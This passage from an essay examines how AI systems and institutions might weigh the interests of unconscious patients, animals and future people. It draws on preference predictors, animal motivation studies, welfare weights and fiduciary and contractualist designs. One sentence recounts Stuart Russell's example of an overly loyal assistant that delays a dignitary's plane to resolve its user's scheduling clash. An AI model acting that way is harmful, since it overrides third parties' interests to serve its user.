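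Earp and colleagues would also rather follow a patient's deeper values than predict exactly what the patient would say. If a man's terror of needles would have made him refuse an injection he needed, they would give it to him. Most people would probably agree in that case, but somebody has to decide which refusals come from fear and which from conviction, and a relative or developer who dislikes a refusal will be tempted to call it fear. The proxy is then close to deciding by the patient's best interests while claiming to report the patient's will.

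The best answer is to use the technology before the person loses capacity. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal for a model to draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves. This lets the person catch errors and turns the prediction into a choice. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for a similar shift in the purpose of digital tools. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, describes the system under development there as a "co-pilot" that takes people through scenarios and learns how their priorities change.

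Proxies' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A son may inherit the house, or be unable to face his mother's death, and the hospital may need the bed. Both may present their own interests as the mother's wishes. Earp and colleagues think a predictor could help. If its prediction differs from what the son says his mother would want, he has to explain why, and his explanation may reveal that money or grief is affecting his judgement.

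However, they also say that families may decline to consult the predictor unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and a son with something to hide would decline. Whoever controls the predictor may also have a conflict of interest. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said his trust would depend on who ran and owned the bot. A hospital that pays for both the software and the intensive-care beds has a reason to prefer a model that predicts that patients would refuse treatment, and a family could almost never detect a slight bias of this kind. Fiduciary duties, which legally oblige a proxy to put the patient first, apply more easily to a son than to a model.

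Shalowitz and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide. The woman who wanted her children to know that everybody had tried could choose her children, and the one who distrusted relatives could choose the predictor and require the hospital to consult it. This leaves out everyone who never records a choice, including babies, who can't.

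## Animals and future people: interests without ballots

A model of an unconscious patient's preferences can start from something the patient once wrote or told a friend. Animals leave no such record, and people not yet born have not said or done anything, so anyone who votes on their behalf needs another kind of evidence or has to guess.

### What an animal will work for

Animals show preferences. In a preference test, researchers offer an animal two or more options and record which one it chooses most often or spends most time with. A motivation test puts an obstacle, such as a heavy door, in front of an option and measures how hard the animal will work to reach it. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains the idea, taken from economics, that as the required effort rises, an animal cuts back only a little on necessities but a lot on luxuries. Researchers can also look for signs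 of stress, such as the hormone cortisol.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used both methods. Fur farms kept mink in wire cages about 90 centimetres long and 40 wide. Critics said this frustrated animals that swim, hunt and patrol long territories in the wild. Others argued that farmed mink must have adapted, because they were healthy and bred well. The researchers gave each of 16 farm-raised mink an ordinary cage and seven extra compartments. One compartment had a pool, another a raised platform, and others a second nest made of hay, toys, a tunnel, or new objects such as traffic cones, replaced daily. The seventh was empty. The researchers put weights of up to 1.25 kilograms on the doors and kept each weight on for a week.

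The pool came first on every measure of value. The mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay nest, which came second, according to Science News' *Consumer survey*. The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the cortisol in their urine. A manuscript of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gives these results:

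| What the mink could not reach | Change in cortisol |
|---|---|
| Food | +50.0% |
| Pool | +33.8% |
| Second nest | No increase |
| Empty compartment | No increase |

Mason and colleagues concluded that cages frustrate mink, mainly by preventing them from swimming. Their results are good evidence that mink who know a pool want to get back to it. The manuscript's claim that the stress of losing the pool is indistinguishable from the stress of losing food is less convincing. The reported test statistic for the difference is 2.47, which would normally be significant with 14 animals, so either the figure or the conclusion must be wrong.

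Later studies suggest that some of the pool's appeal was exercise. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, an opinion by experts at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes two experiments that offered mink both open water and a running wheel. The mink kept using both but spent more time in the wheel. The EFSA experts also point out that the empty compartment was tiny. A mink that won't push hard for a second empty box might still push hard for a large enclosure.

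The same kind of test works on larger animals. *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed* found that, after milking, cows pushed as hard to get outside as to get fresh feed, and pushed harder to get outside in the evening than in the morning. In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, ten cows pushed about as much weight for a mechanical brush as for feed, and less for empty space.

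### From a heavy door to a ranking

The earlier barn example assumed that hens would rank low crowding first. Turning measurements into such a ballot requires several assumptions, which the mink data illustrate.

An animal's choices can only rank the options researchers offered. The mink data support ranking a cage with a pool above the same cage without one, but not ranking either against a large enclosure with trees and no pool. The choices also depend on what the animals are used to. *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior* reports that cows with a free choice spent from 8 to 72 per cent of their time on pasture, depending on the study. The cows in the 8 per cent study had grown up indoors, which may be why they mostly stayed there. If an animal avoids something it has never experienced, that is weak evidence that the thing would make it worse off.

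Researchers also have to choose how to measure the value an animal places on a resource. Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, warn that when the door to a resource is made heavier, animals often make fewer but longer visits and use the resource more intensely. Time spent with a resource can therefore give a misleading picture of its value. They prefer to measure the heaviest door an animal will push open, although in the mink experiment this measure could not go above the heaviest door used.

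Stress hormones are ambiguous too, because the body releases cortisol during exercise as well as distress. The EFSA experts note that mink who ran more in their wheels had higher cortisol, so a system that treated cortisol simply as a sign of suffering might take the wheels away. In the pool experiment, the mink whose cortisol rose most when they lost the pool also had the largest increases in activity.

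Even a perfect ranking of each animal's preferences would not put different species on one scale. A cow pushes more weight than a mink to reach something it wants because it is stronger. Researchers can correct for this by using food as a reference and asking whether a cow values pasture as much as its feed. But this compares species only if food matters equally to all of them. Developers need the same kind of assumption to compare strength of preference between people.

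### Letting an AI system read the data

Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, proposes using AI systems to work out what is good for each species. The systems would receive as much data about animals as possible, including heart rates, hormone levels, facial expressions, movements recorded by implanted microchips, and pictures from camera traps and satellites. They would then look for patterns using methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. One day they might communicate with animals directly or infer their welfare from brain activity. Because there are so many species, researchers could study a few "indicator species" and generalise from them.

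Ziesche wants the systems to have raw data rather than people's conclusions about it, because people who eat meat or want land have a reason to misread the evidence. The worry is fair, but raw data do not remove it. People still chose where to put the sensors, and body sensors are more common on farms than in the wild. The data also do not come labeled with which states are good and which are bad. As the running wheels show, a system needs an idea of welfare before it can tell whether an animal is distressed or enjoying a run.

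A system could start combining the values it finds by respecting a list of human and animal rights. Ziesche thinks it should go further, for two reasons. Animals sometimes want things that harm them, such as unhealthy food or scratching a wound, and a system that understood their long-term interests could override these wishes. Animals' interests also conflict, most obviously when one eats another. Ziesche suggests that AI systems might help reduce suffering in the wild, for example by developing drugs or preventing predation, but leaves open whether such interventions would do more good than harm.

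The proposal includes an essential safeguard: it gives weight to self-preservation, because a system told only to minimise animal suffering could succeed by painlessly killing every animal. However, Ziesche assumes that species hold this value as well as individuals, and concludes that a system should put conservation first. A rhinoceros presumably wants to stay alive, but it is much less clear that it wants rhinoceroses to exist in 200 years. Conservation may be right, but the evidence for it does not come from the animals' preferences.

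Ziesche does not settle how to combine human and animal values or which species are sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. The result would depend mostly on the answers to these questions.

### What a squirrel would want if it knew more

Ziesche's suggestion for overriding short-sighted wishes comes from coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent system. The system would model each person's mind in detail and work out how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that converged. The system would make these improvements only to the models, not to people's actual minds.

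Baum doubts that more thinking always leads to better views. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully from the idea that creating a person can harm but never benefit them, and concluded that people should stop having children, which would end humanity. Most people would prefer the view he presumably held before he started. The result may also depend on whether the models reflect alone or in a group, since groups can help people be considerate but can also pressure them to conform.

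Yudkowsky's version includes only living humans. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, wants to extend it to every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including digital minds. He compares the human-only version to one that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the system. In each case, those left out would matter only as far as those included cared about them, and factory farming suggests that humans might not care enough about animals. Moret fears enormous suffering if a civilisation with such a system spread wildlife to other planets or ran vast numbers of simulated animals.

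Moret reports several of Yudkowsky's objections to including animals directly. Yudkowsky argues that if people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will include this anyway. He also argues that including animals directly might produce goals that humans would hate, and would be unfair to people who don't want it. Moret replies that relying on people's extrapolated wishes gambles with other beings' lives, and that fairness to those who object is no reason to exclude those whom the system affects. Moret adds that Yudkowsky would include small children and people who have never heard of AI, though they have no power over the decision either.

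The argument for including animals is stronger than the argument for extrapolating their wishes. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like. A person who knew more could still build on their existing values and reasons. But if a squirrel were improved until it could follow an argument about land use, its vote would mostly reflect the choices of whoever designed the improvements.

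The wish not to suffer intensely can probably be attributed to animals without any extrapolation. Moret uses this wish to answer the worry that a system might adopt predators' violent goals, arguing that the victims' desire to avoid suffering would outweigh those goals. This is plausible, but it requires a rule that accounts for the number of victims and how strongly they feel, which the proposal does not specify.

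Moret also gives reasons not to try. A system built to care about digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. A programming error that reversed its goal would be far worse than the same error in a less ambitious system. People who prefer the human-only version might react so strongly that animals ended up worse off.

### How much to specify in advance

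Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* (2026) asks how little developers would need to teach a system for it to be good for animals. Possible targets range from broad principles such as compassion to specific outcomes such as replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells. The essay's author grows less certain as the targets become more specific, as these levels of confidence show:

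| Belief | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Treat sentient beings with compassion | 99.9% |
| Treat animals as sentient and use the best evidence on how much they can feel | 98% |
| Work to reduce suffering and increase happiness | 85% |
| Abolish the killing of sentient animals for food, clothing and research | 70% |
| Hens in battery cages have lives worth living | 10% |

The essay proposes that developers set the top-level principles and leave the harder questions to more capable future systems. It argues that developers can't rely on intelligence alone to supply those principles, because many intelligent people who believe in compassion give animals almost no weight. It also points out that current training could not convey a table like this, since a model can learn to recite "98 per cent" without acting on it.

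One suggestion is to train models on practical cases where agreement is easier, such as a purchasing system that should buy higher-welfare eggs if they cost only a little more. A team that the author managed found that most models call animal welfare important when asked directly, but differ much more in whether they defend it when a user pushes back. Training on practical cases could well fix that inconsistency. The essay acknowledges that it is unknown whether the lesson would carry over to a question like ending predation. That question also has no agreed answer to check a model's answer against.

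People could also ask a language model to speak for an animal. In *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score answers by how much they considered the animal's own perspective. Answers written from the standpoint of public opinion averaged 92 out of 100 for dogs, 45 for pigs and 23 for shrimps. Ghose and colleagues present this as an unvalidated first attempt. The scores help show which animals people neglect, but the "animal's perspective" still comes from a model trained on human writing, and no animal can correct it.

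### Should anyone vote for animals?

Several philosophers want people to cast votes on animals' behalf. In Ioan-Radu Motoarcă's version, political parties would jointly appoint a neutral committee of scientific experts, which would vote only on matters that clearly affect animals, and not on bankruptcy law, for example. Motoarcă thinks this can work because animals' interests are fairly simple compared with people's.

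In *Representing Animals*, Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024) use that premise to argue against the proposal. If animals' interests are as simple as not being hurt, killed or starved, everyone already knows them, and a committee that deliberates about them adds nothing. If the committee is instead allowed to decide what the interests are, people with something to gain will try to control it. In Portugal, bullfighters claim to be the true representatives of the bull, which they say enjoys the fight and feels no pain. Factory farmers could make similar claims.

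Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan also argue that a committee can't speak truthfully for animals. People accept that parents decide for small children because parents are close to their children, know them well and want what is best for them. A committee has no such relationship with the animals it represents. It would also probably share the majority's prejudices, protecting dogs but not pigs or rats. They compare such a committee to one made up of white men that surveys women's preferences and then makes laws for them. They would rather give animals constitutional rights that no vote can remove.

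The warning about who would control the committee is persuasive. The claim that deliberation is redundant is weaker, because simple interests can still produce hard decisions. Everybody may agree that hens want more space, but someone will still have to decide, whether or not the hens have a representative, how much space justifies a higher price for eggs, or whether to prefer a system with more room but more disease. The argument from closeness is also weaker than it seems, because the person closest to a farmed hen is the farmer, and even relatives predict patients' treatment choices correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

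Supporters of representation answer the comparison with women by pointing out that women could speak for themselves. Robert Goodin, another supporter, accepts that proxies are second-best but thinks they are better than nothing. That depends on the proxy. A bullfighter who held an official vote on behalf of bulls would be worse for them than no proxy at all, as the farmer's ballot was for the hens.

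Supporters also disagree about what representation should mean, as the conversation in *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* shows (Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, 2021). Janneke Vink separates the people who control a government from everyone it governs. Children and people with severe cognitive disabilities may not be in the first group, but a legitimate democracy must consider their interests, and she argues that it must do the same for sentient animals. Humans would still make the decisions, but the law would require them to take animals into account.

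Sue Donaldson distrusts this division because men once used it to govern women, and empires used it to govern colonies. She wants institutions that respond to what animals do, including their choices about where to live, whom to live with and how to spend their days. Vink replies that a dog's choice of walk is not a political act, just as being a good cook doesn't qualify someone for law school. Donaldson answers that refusing to give up a bus seat isn't normally political either, but it was when Rosa Parks did it under segregation.

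For an AI system, the two views lead to different designs. Vink's would require the system in a barn to consider the hens' interests in every decision. Donaldson's would give the hens some control. For example, they could open doors to move between areas, and the system would adjust the space to how they used it. The second design depends less on a human proxy, and it resembles the mink experiment except that the animals' choices would permanently change their living conditions.

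### Counting heads, minds or stakes

Anyone who gives animals weight in a decision must also decide how much. Suppose a plan affects 1,000 people, 2,000 pigs and a million shrimps. One option is to count every individual equally. Another is to weight each by its welfare range, an estimate of how much pleasure and suffering it can feel compared with a human. Anima International cites estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities. For a pig, the middle estimate is 0.515 of a human, with a plausible range from 0.005 to 1.031. For a shrimp it is 0.031, with a range from 0 to 1.149. Each method gives the three groups very different shares of the total weight:

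| Method | People | Pigs | Shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per individual | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Middle estimates of welfare range | 3.0% | 3.1% | 93.9% |
| Lowest plausible estimates | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Highest plausible estimates | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

The shrimps' share varies from nothing to almost everything across the estimates the researchers consider plausible. More research could narrow this range, but a designer who needs an answer now can get nearly any result by choosing which estimate to use.

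Weighting by stakes makes the numbers more manageable, because most decisions don't affect everyone equally. A group's weight is its number of members, times their welfare range, times the share of that range that depends on the decision. Suppose moving a noisy road would change the people's welfare by 1 per cent of their range and the pigs' by 20 per cent, but would not affect the shrimps. With the middle estimates, the people get a weight of 10, the pigs 206 and the shrimps none. The million shrimps therefore have no influence on where the road goes, though they would still dominate a decision about their pond.

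This seems the best of the three methods because it is based on how the decision affects each party. But it uses every uncertain number in the table and adds another. It also treats the number of animals as fixed, although on a farm that number is often what people are deciding.

*Animal welfare* (Espinosa and Treich, 2021) models a society that eats animals and maximises human welfare plus animal welfare multiplied by some weight. A higher weight increases meat consumption if the animals' lives are worth living and reduces it if they are not. As a simplified example, suppose the benefit to humans of each extra thousand animals is 10 minus the number of thousands already on farms. With no weight on animals, the best number is 10,000. With a weight of 2, the best number rises to 12,000 if the lives of each thousand animals are worth +1 on the same scale, and falls to 4,000 if they are worth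 −3.

The result can surprise people who expect concern for animals to mean fewer farms. It depends on treating an extra happy animal as a gain, even though it would have missed nothing if nobody had bred it. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, found strong public support for counting animals' welfare directly, but people's overall judgements did not fit the view that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller number of very good ones.

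### A choice that changes the voters

This difficulty is greater for future people. An ordinary voting rule combines ballots from a fixed list of voters. If the decision affects who will be born, that list can't be fixed until the decision has been made.

Suppose a town of 100 people must choose between using up its groundwater and saving it. Sixty want to use it and 40 want to save it. Using it would bring jobs, so 150 people would live there in 80 years, compared with 90 if the town saved the water. These would be different people, because the choice would affect who moved to the town, who met whom and when they had children. The result of a vote depends on which of them are on the list and on what they would vote for:

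| Voters | If future people back the choice that led to their birth | If future people want the water saved |
|---|---|---|
| Present residents only | Use it, 60–40 | Use it, 60–40 |
| Present residents and those born if the town uses it | Use it, 210–40 | Save it, 190–60 |
| Present residents and those born if the town saves it | Save it, 130–60 | Save it, 130–60 |
| Present residents and everyone who might be born | Use it, 210–130 | Save it, 280–60 |

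In the middle column, each choice creates the majority that approves of it. That approval would be a poor reason to use up the water, but it is hard to say which list is right. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the underlying puzzle, now called the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). People born in the dry town can't complain that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Unanimity doesn't help either, because it compares options for the same set of people.

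The right-hand column avoids the puzzle because "a resident in 80 years" is a role that somebody will fill, and whoever fills it will need water. This works well for basic needs but doesn't settle how many residents there should be, a question on which the total and the average can give different answers. If life in the dry town were worth 4 units a person and life in the other town 6, the dry town would have the higher total, 600 to 540, but the lower average.

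Moret faces the same problem because his system is supposed to count future beings. If it maximised the satisfaction of everyone who would exist after its actions, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and then ignore everyone else. He therefore proposes that the system act at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist then, and include new beings once they exist.

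This removes the system's incentive to create voters who are easy to satisfy, but it doesn't stop others from wanting to create voters who agree with them. Suppose six of ten existing beings want to create a hundred others who share their values. Under majority rule they could do so, and the other four would never win again. Moret expects extrapolated minds to foresee and avoid such bad outcomes, but this outcome isn't bad for the six. New beings also get protection only once they exist, so a system could create beings that suffer and only then respond to their wishes.

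### Speaking as a resident of 2060

Researchers in Japan have tried giving future people a voice by asking living people to represent them. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues call this approach Future Design. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested it with a laboratory game. Groups of three chose between two options, one of which paid them more but reduced what later groups could get. When nobody represented the later groups, 28 per cent chose the option that was better for those groups. When one member was assigned to speak for future generations, 60 per cent did.

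That is a large effect for such a small change, and the representative did not need a majority to produce it. But the stakes were small sums of money, and everyone could see exactly how their choice would affect the later groups. The effects of decisions about pensions or climate policy are much less clear.

The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried the method on its own plans in 2015. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. Hara and colleagues (2019) report that the present-day groups tended to start from current problems, while the imaginary residents of 2060 were more willing to propose measures that were difficult or slow to bring benefits. The groups then negotiated a joint plan.

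These studies show that role-play changes what living people choose, but not whether it helps them judge correctly what future people will want, because nobody can yet ask the people of 2060. Participants still rely on their present values and knowledge, and may also guess what the organisers hope to hear. A resident of 1960 who imagined the present might have asked for wider roads and not thought of the internet. The method is more reliable for needs that are unlikely to change, such as clean water or working pipes, than for tastes.

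Developers could use the same technique when collecting feedback for an AI system, for example by asking some jurors to rank responses as if they lived in 2060. This would cost little, and developers could compare the rankings with those of an ordinary jury. A language model could also play a future resident, but there would be even less to correct its mistakes than there is for a person.

### Official representatives

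Role-play lasts only as long as the meeting, so some political theorists want permanent representatives. Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that parliaments include representatives of future generations and of animals. Since neither group can vote, living people would have to elect these representatives, and Dobson suggested that campaigners for environmental sustainability vote on behalf of future generations. These voters would probably take the long term seriously, but they hold one view of what future people need. Someone who cared more about medical research or economic growth could also claim to speak for future people.

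Future people cannot have seats in proportion to their number. Baum notes that Earth should remain habitable for roughly a few billion more years, so giving every future person a vote would leave the living with almost no say. A fixed share of seats avoids this, and the laboratory game suggests that even a minority voice can have an effect.

The offices that governments have created to represent future generations mostly advise. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary created a separate commissioner in 2008 and merged the post into its general ombudsman's office in 2012. A 2015 law gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes. Bodies that refuse must explain why publicly. The commissioner opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the Welsh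 government dropped it in 2019, although the government also cited the cost.

An adviser who can demand reasons is probably more useful than one who only writes reports, and may be easier to keep in place than one with a veto. But in all three countries, living people decide whether the office exists, and future people can't vote to restore it if it is abolished.

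## Protections that do not depend on a vote

Voting on behalf of an absent party helps only if the proxy votes honestly and the vote carries enough weight. Law and medicine also use protections that do not require a vote, such as rules that forbid certain outcomes regardless of what anyone prefers.

### Removing options before the vote

In the barn example, the farmer and the retailer rank high crowding (X) first, medium (Y) second and low (Z) third, and the regulator ranks Y, X, Z. Under the Borda rule, X wins. If the law sets a minimum amount of space per hen and X falls short of it, the system removes X before anybody votes. All three participants prefer Y to Z, so Y then wins under any voting rule that respects unanimity. The hens get more space without having a ballot, and nobody has to work out how they would rank the options.

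The rule has to remove X from the list completely, so that no number of farmers can bring it back. If the system only deducted 3 points from X, Y would win by 4 points to 2, but three more farmers with the same ranking would put X back in front by 8 to 7.

Baum and Slavkovik place such a filter before an AI system's final choice. In their model, the system first identifies the morally relevant facts about each option, then sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. It chooses only among the permissible ones, so a vote at that last stage cannot restore an option the system has already ruled out.

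*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes building AI systems in general around a "non-negotiable floor". A system would aim to be competent, but could not sacrifice factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for better results. People's differing values would have influence only above the floor. This floor alone would not help the hens, because an accurate, honest and lawful system could still choose X wherever X is legal. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) instead proposes a welfare floor to protect "existing moral patients", beings whose welfare matters morally. That could cover hens, but not people not yet born.

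The harm floors described earlier for kidney allocation and similar choices need an estimate of each person's preferences. A minimum-space rule needs only a number, though the number matters a great deal. Suppose X gives each hen 500 square centimetres, Y gives 1,000 and Z gives 2,000:

| Legal minimum (square centimetres) | Options left | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | X, Y, Z | X |
| 750 | Y, Z | Y |
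| 1,500 | Z | Z |

With only three options, lawmakers have plenty of room for error, because any minimum above 500 and up to 1,000 produces Y. But if the farmer can propose any level of crowding, he will propose the tightest legal one. With a minimum of 750, a new option of exactly 750 takes X's old place in everyone's ranking and beats Y by 5 points to 4. The hens get only the minimum, so whoever sets the minimum decides the outcome. The farmer might also save money on something the rule doesn't cover, such as clean litter.

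Minimum standards can also conflict with each other. Suppose the barn has a minimum temperature as well, and the heating fails on a winter night. Crowding the hens together would keep them warm but break the space rule. Kazeev and Phan have the system refuse when no option satisfies every constraint. That works for a chatbot, but the hens have to be housed somewhere. Baum and Slavkovik suggest choosing the least objectionable option, asking a person or postponing the decision. The hens would get cold while they waited for a postponed decision, so designers should decide beforehand which standard takes priority.

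### Whom a loyal system serves

Lawmakers can't foresee every way of harming a hen. A duty of loyalty is more flexible than specific rules, because it obliges someone to look after another party's interests in each new situation. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Shekman, 2023) defines a fiduciary as a trusted agent with a legal duty of loyalty and care towards the principal who employs them. Babies and hens can't employ anyone, but the law already places similar duties on guardians and trustees, even though the people they look after often did not choose them.

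*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI assistants. A system is loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, discloses those that remain and puts the user's interests first. Users or auditors should be able to inspect its goals. Aguirre and colleagues think an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But its developer does have interests, and the paper's first criterion is that a system should not steer people towards whatever pays its creators or funders.

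Disclosure may not be enough, because people ignore long terms of use. An unconscious patient can't read the terms, so disclosure helps the patient only if an auditor reads them and can act.

A larger problem is that the system owes this kind of loyalty to its user. In the barn, the user is the farmer, and a perfectly loyal system would choose X. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a related objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his example, a user has accidentally agreed to dinner with both his wife and the secretary-general on the same evening, so his loyal assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that more advanced assistants could give other people's interests a required minimum weight and observe some hard ethical limits.

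In the earlier barn example, adding part of the hens' interest scores to the farmer's own could change his ranking, and a required minimum weight would work the same way. Any weight between 0.25 and 1.5 makes Y the winner. But designers must first decide that "others" includes hens.

They could instead make the system loyal to the hens, in which case it would choose Z regardless of the effect on the farmer. Such one-sidedness suits an advocate better than a judge, so it would make more sense for a loyal trustee, human or artificial, to argue the hens' case and for someone else to decide. The trustee would have to use the best-interests standard used in medicine. Aguirre and colleagues would prefer a loyal system to learn its user's values from the user's own choices, but it can't do this for someone who has made none, such as a newborn baby.

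LaCroix uses economic theory to explain how a gap in information can lead to bad results even when a principal and an agent want the same thing. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does, to judge beforehand whether the agent is suitable, or to prove to a court what happened. The hens have all three problems, so a duty of loyalty to them requires someone else who can inspect the trustee's records and replace the trustee. Otherwise, a farmer could name himself the hens' trustee and carry on as before.

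### Appeal, review and reversal

A right of appeal deals with a bad decision after it has been made, whereas minimum standards and trustees are meant to prevent one. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, lists appeal and redress among the ways the guidelines aim to secure justice. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), when an algorithm wrongly rejects someone's loan or job application, that person must be able to learn the reason, complain, get a correction and, if necessary, receive compensation.

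The hens cannot complain for themselves, so somebody else needs the right to do it for them. Two old legal principles, which *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* (2020) groups under "natural justice", can guide the design of the appeal process. The first is that each side gets a chance to state its case, so a welfare charity or an inspector must be able to appeal without the farmer's permission. The second is that nobody may judge their own case, so neither the farmer nor the retailer can decide the appeal. If the vote chose X, the inspector could show how many hens were injured at that level of crowding, and an independent reviewer could order the system to switch to Y.

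Relying on complaints is risky when the harmed party cannot complain. A review could instead start automatically, for instance whenever deaths or injuries in the barn passed a set level. This again requires choosing a number, and the sensors must measure the right thing, since hens can be miserable without dying.

Appeals also take time. A two-year appeal will usually end after the flock it concerns is dead, so it can help only later flocks. The reviewer could reduce this problem by ordering the system to use Y during the appeal. If the farmer wins, he will have lost some income, but that is easier to make up for than a year in a crowded barn.

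The same reasoning favours options that people can undo. Doctors can start a treatment for an unconscious patient and stop it later, but they can't reverse a death. If the patient may recover enough to speak, treating first keeps the decision open for the patient, who is best placed to make it. But if a patient has signed a form refusing ventilators, each day on one is the harm she wanted to avoid, and stopping later doesn't undo it.

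Reversibility matters most to a party who will eventually be able to take part, such as a child. Future residents of a town can vote to stop using its groundwater, but their vote can't restore what has already been used.

### Standards that stakeholders agree on

These protections limit a vote or correct its result, but some philosophers and AI researchers would replace preference aggregation altogether. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that all relevant stakeholders negotiate. Under this approach, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include refusing to harm other people for its user.

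They see preferences as evidence of people's values and reasons, not as what an AI system should ultimately serve. They point out that annotators usually answer questions such as "Is this response harmless?", not "Which response do you want?". Training from human feedback therefore already teaches models something like the standards of a role, although developers describe it as learning preferences.

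This limits what a majority can decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a model that reproduces their stories, no matter how many users would enjoy it. When people disagree about whether something is harmful, a developer might choose annotators from among those it would affect most, or follow the person who objects most strongly. By analogy, the hens' trustee could have a veto over X. A veto over every option would be too strong, because the trustee could reject both X and Y, leaving only Z.

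In the barn, the relevant role is that of animal keeper, and a good keeper doesn't let animals suffer to save a little money. That standard would probably rule out X. But if the farmer, the retailer and the regulator negotiate the standard among themselves, they may agree that a good keeper does whatever is normal in the industry.

As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state it, the proposal requires all stakeholders to agree, including the absent party. Where the stakeholders haven't actually agreed, they would let a system follow norms that the stakeholders *would* agree to. For an unconscious patient, this amounts to substituted judgement and is prone to the same errors. For hens, someone has to invent a negotiator who has a hen's interests and can bargain.

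*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system might simulate such a bargain. Full negotiation usually takes too much time and too many resources, so the system would choose among less demanding substitutes, from a simulated negotiation to a fixed rule, according to how much accuracy the case needs. One way to define the ideal agreement is as the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each measured against what that party would get without an agreement. Under this definition, an arrangement that leaves any party with no gain scores zero.

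The result depends on what happens without an agreement. With the earlier interest scores, suppose that without a deal there is no barn and every party gets 0:

| Option | Farmer | Retailer | Regulator | Hens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Y is the only option from which everyone gains. More realistically, the farmer would carry on with X if the talks failed. The farmer and the retailer would then each lose 1 unit by moving to Y, so they would refuse, although the hens would gain 4. The hens can't offer the farmer anything in return or threaten to leave.

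This weakness affects the practical case for negotiated standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that self-interested parties will keep to such standards because they all benefit from them and would be penalized for breaking them, but the hens can't penalize anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also offer a more demanding version, in which a standard must be justified to every stakeholder on grounds that none could reasonably reject. That version protects parties with no bargaining power, but the protection rests on a judgement about what is reasonable rather than on the hens' actual agreement.

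### Fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticize two popular targets for alignment: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's actions to the people it affects. In their view, the right target for a society whose members hold different values is a set of principles produced by a fair process.

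*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a longer work on which the same approach draws, suggests that such principles would set the proper scope and character of each party's claims. A claim differs from a preference because somebody can have a claim without expressing it. A baby has a claim to food before it can ask for any, and the claim doesn't get stronger if more people take the baby's side. The retailer may strongly prefer cheaper eggs but have only a weak claim to them against a hen that can't turn around.

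This approach is more promising for absent parties than bargaining because the hens have a claim even without their agreement. But it requires a fair process, and the result can't be explained to the hens. The justification has to satisfy someone who speaks for them, which brings back the problem of choosing a proxy.

A process can depend less on who takes part if it centres on impartial deliberation. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, recommend this change to the bargaining approach of Levine and colleagues. One way to deliberate impartially is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance, which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies to the choice of principles for AI.

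Suppose somebody must choose a level of crowding without knowing which party they will be. If they might be any of the four, including the hens, Y has the best average score (3, against 2.25 for X and 2 for Z) and the best score for the worst-off party. If they know they will be one of the three humans, X has the best average, at 3 against 2.67 for Y. The result therefore depends on which positions someone has decided to include behind the veil. The claims approach can work without the hens' agreement, but only if someone has already decided that hens have claims.

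### Principles as voters

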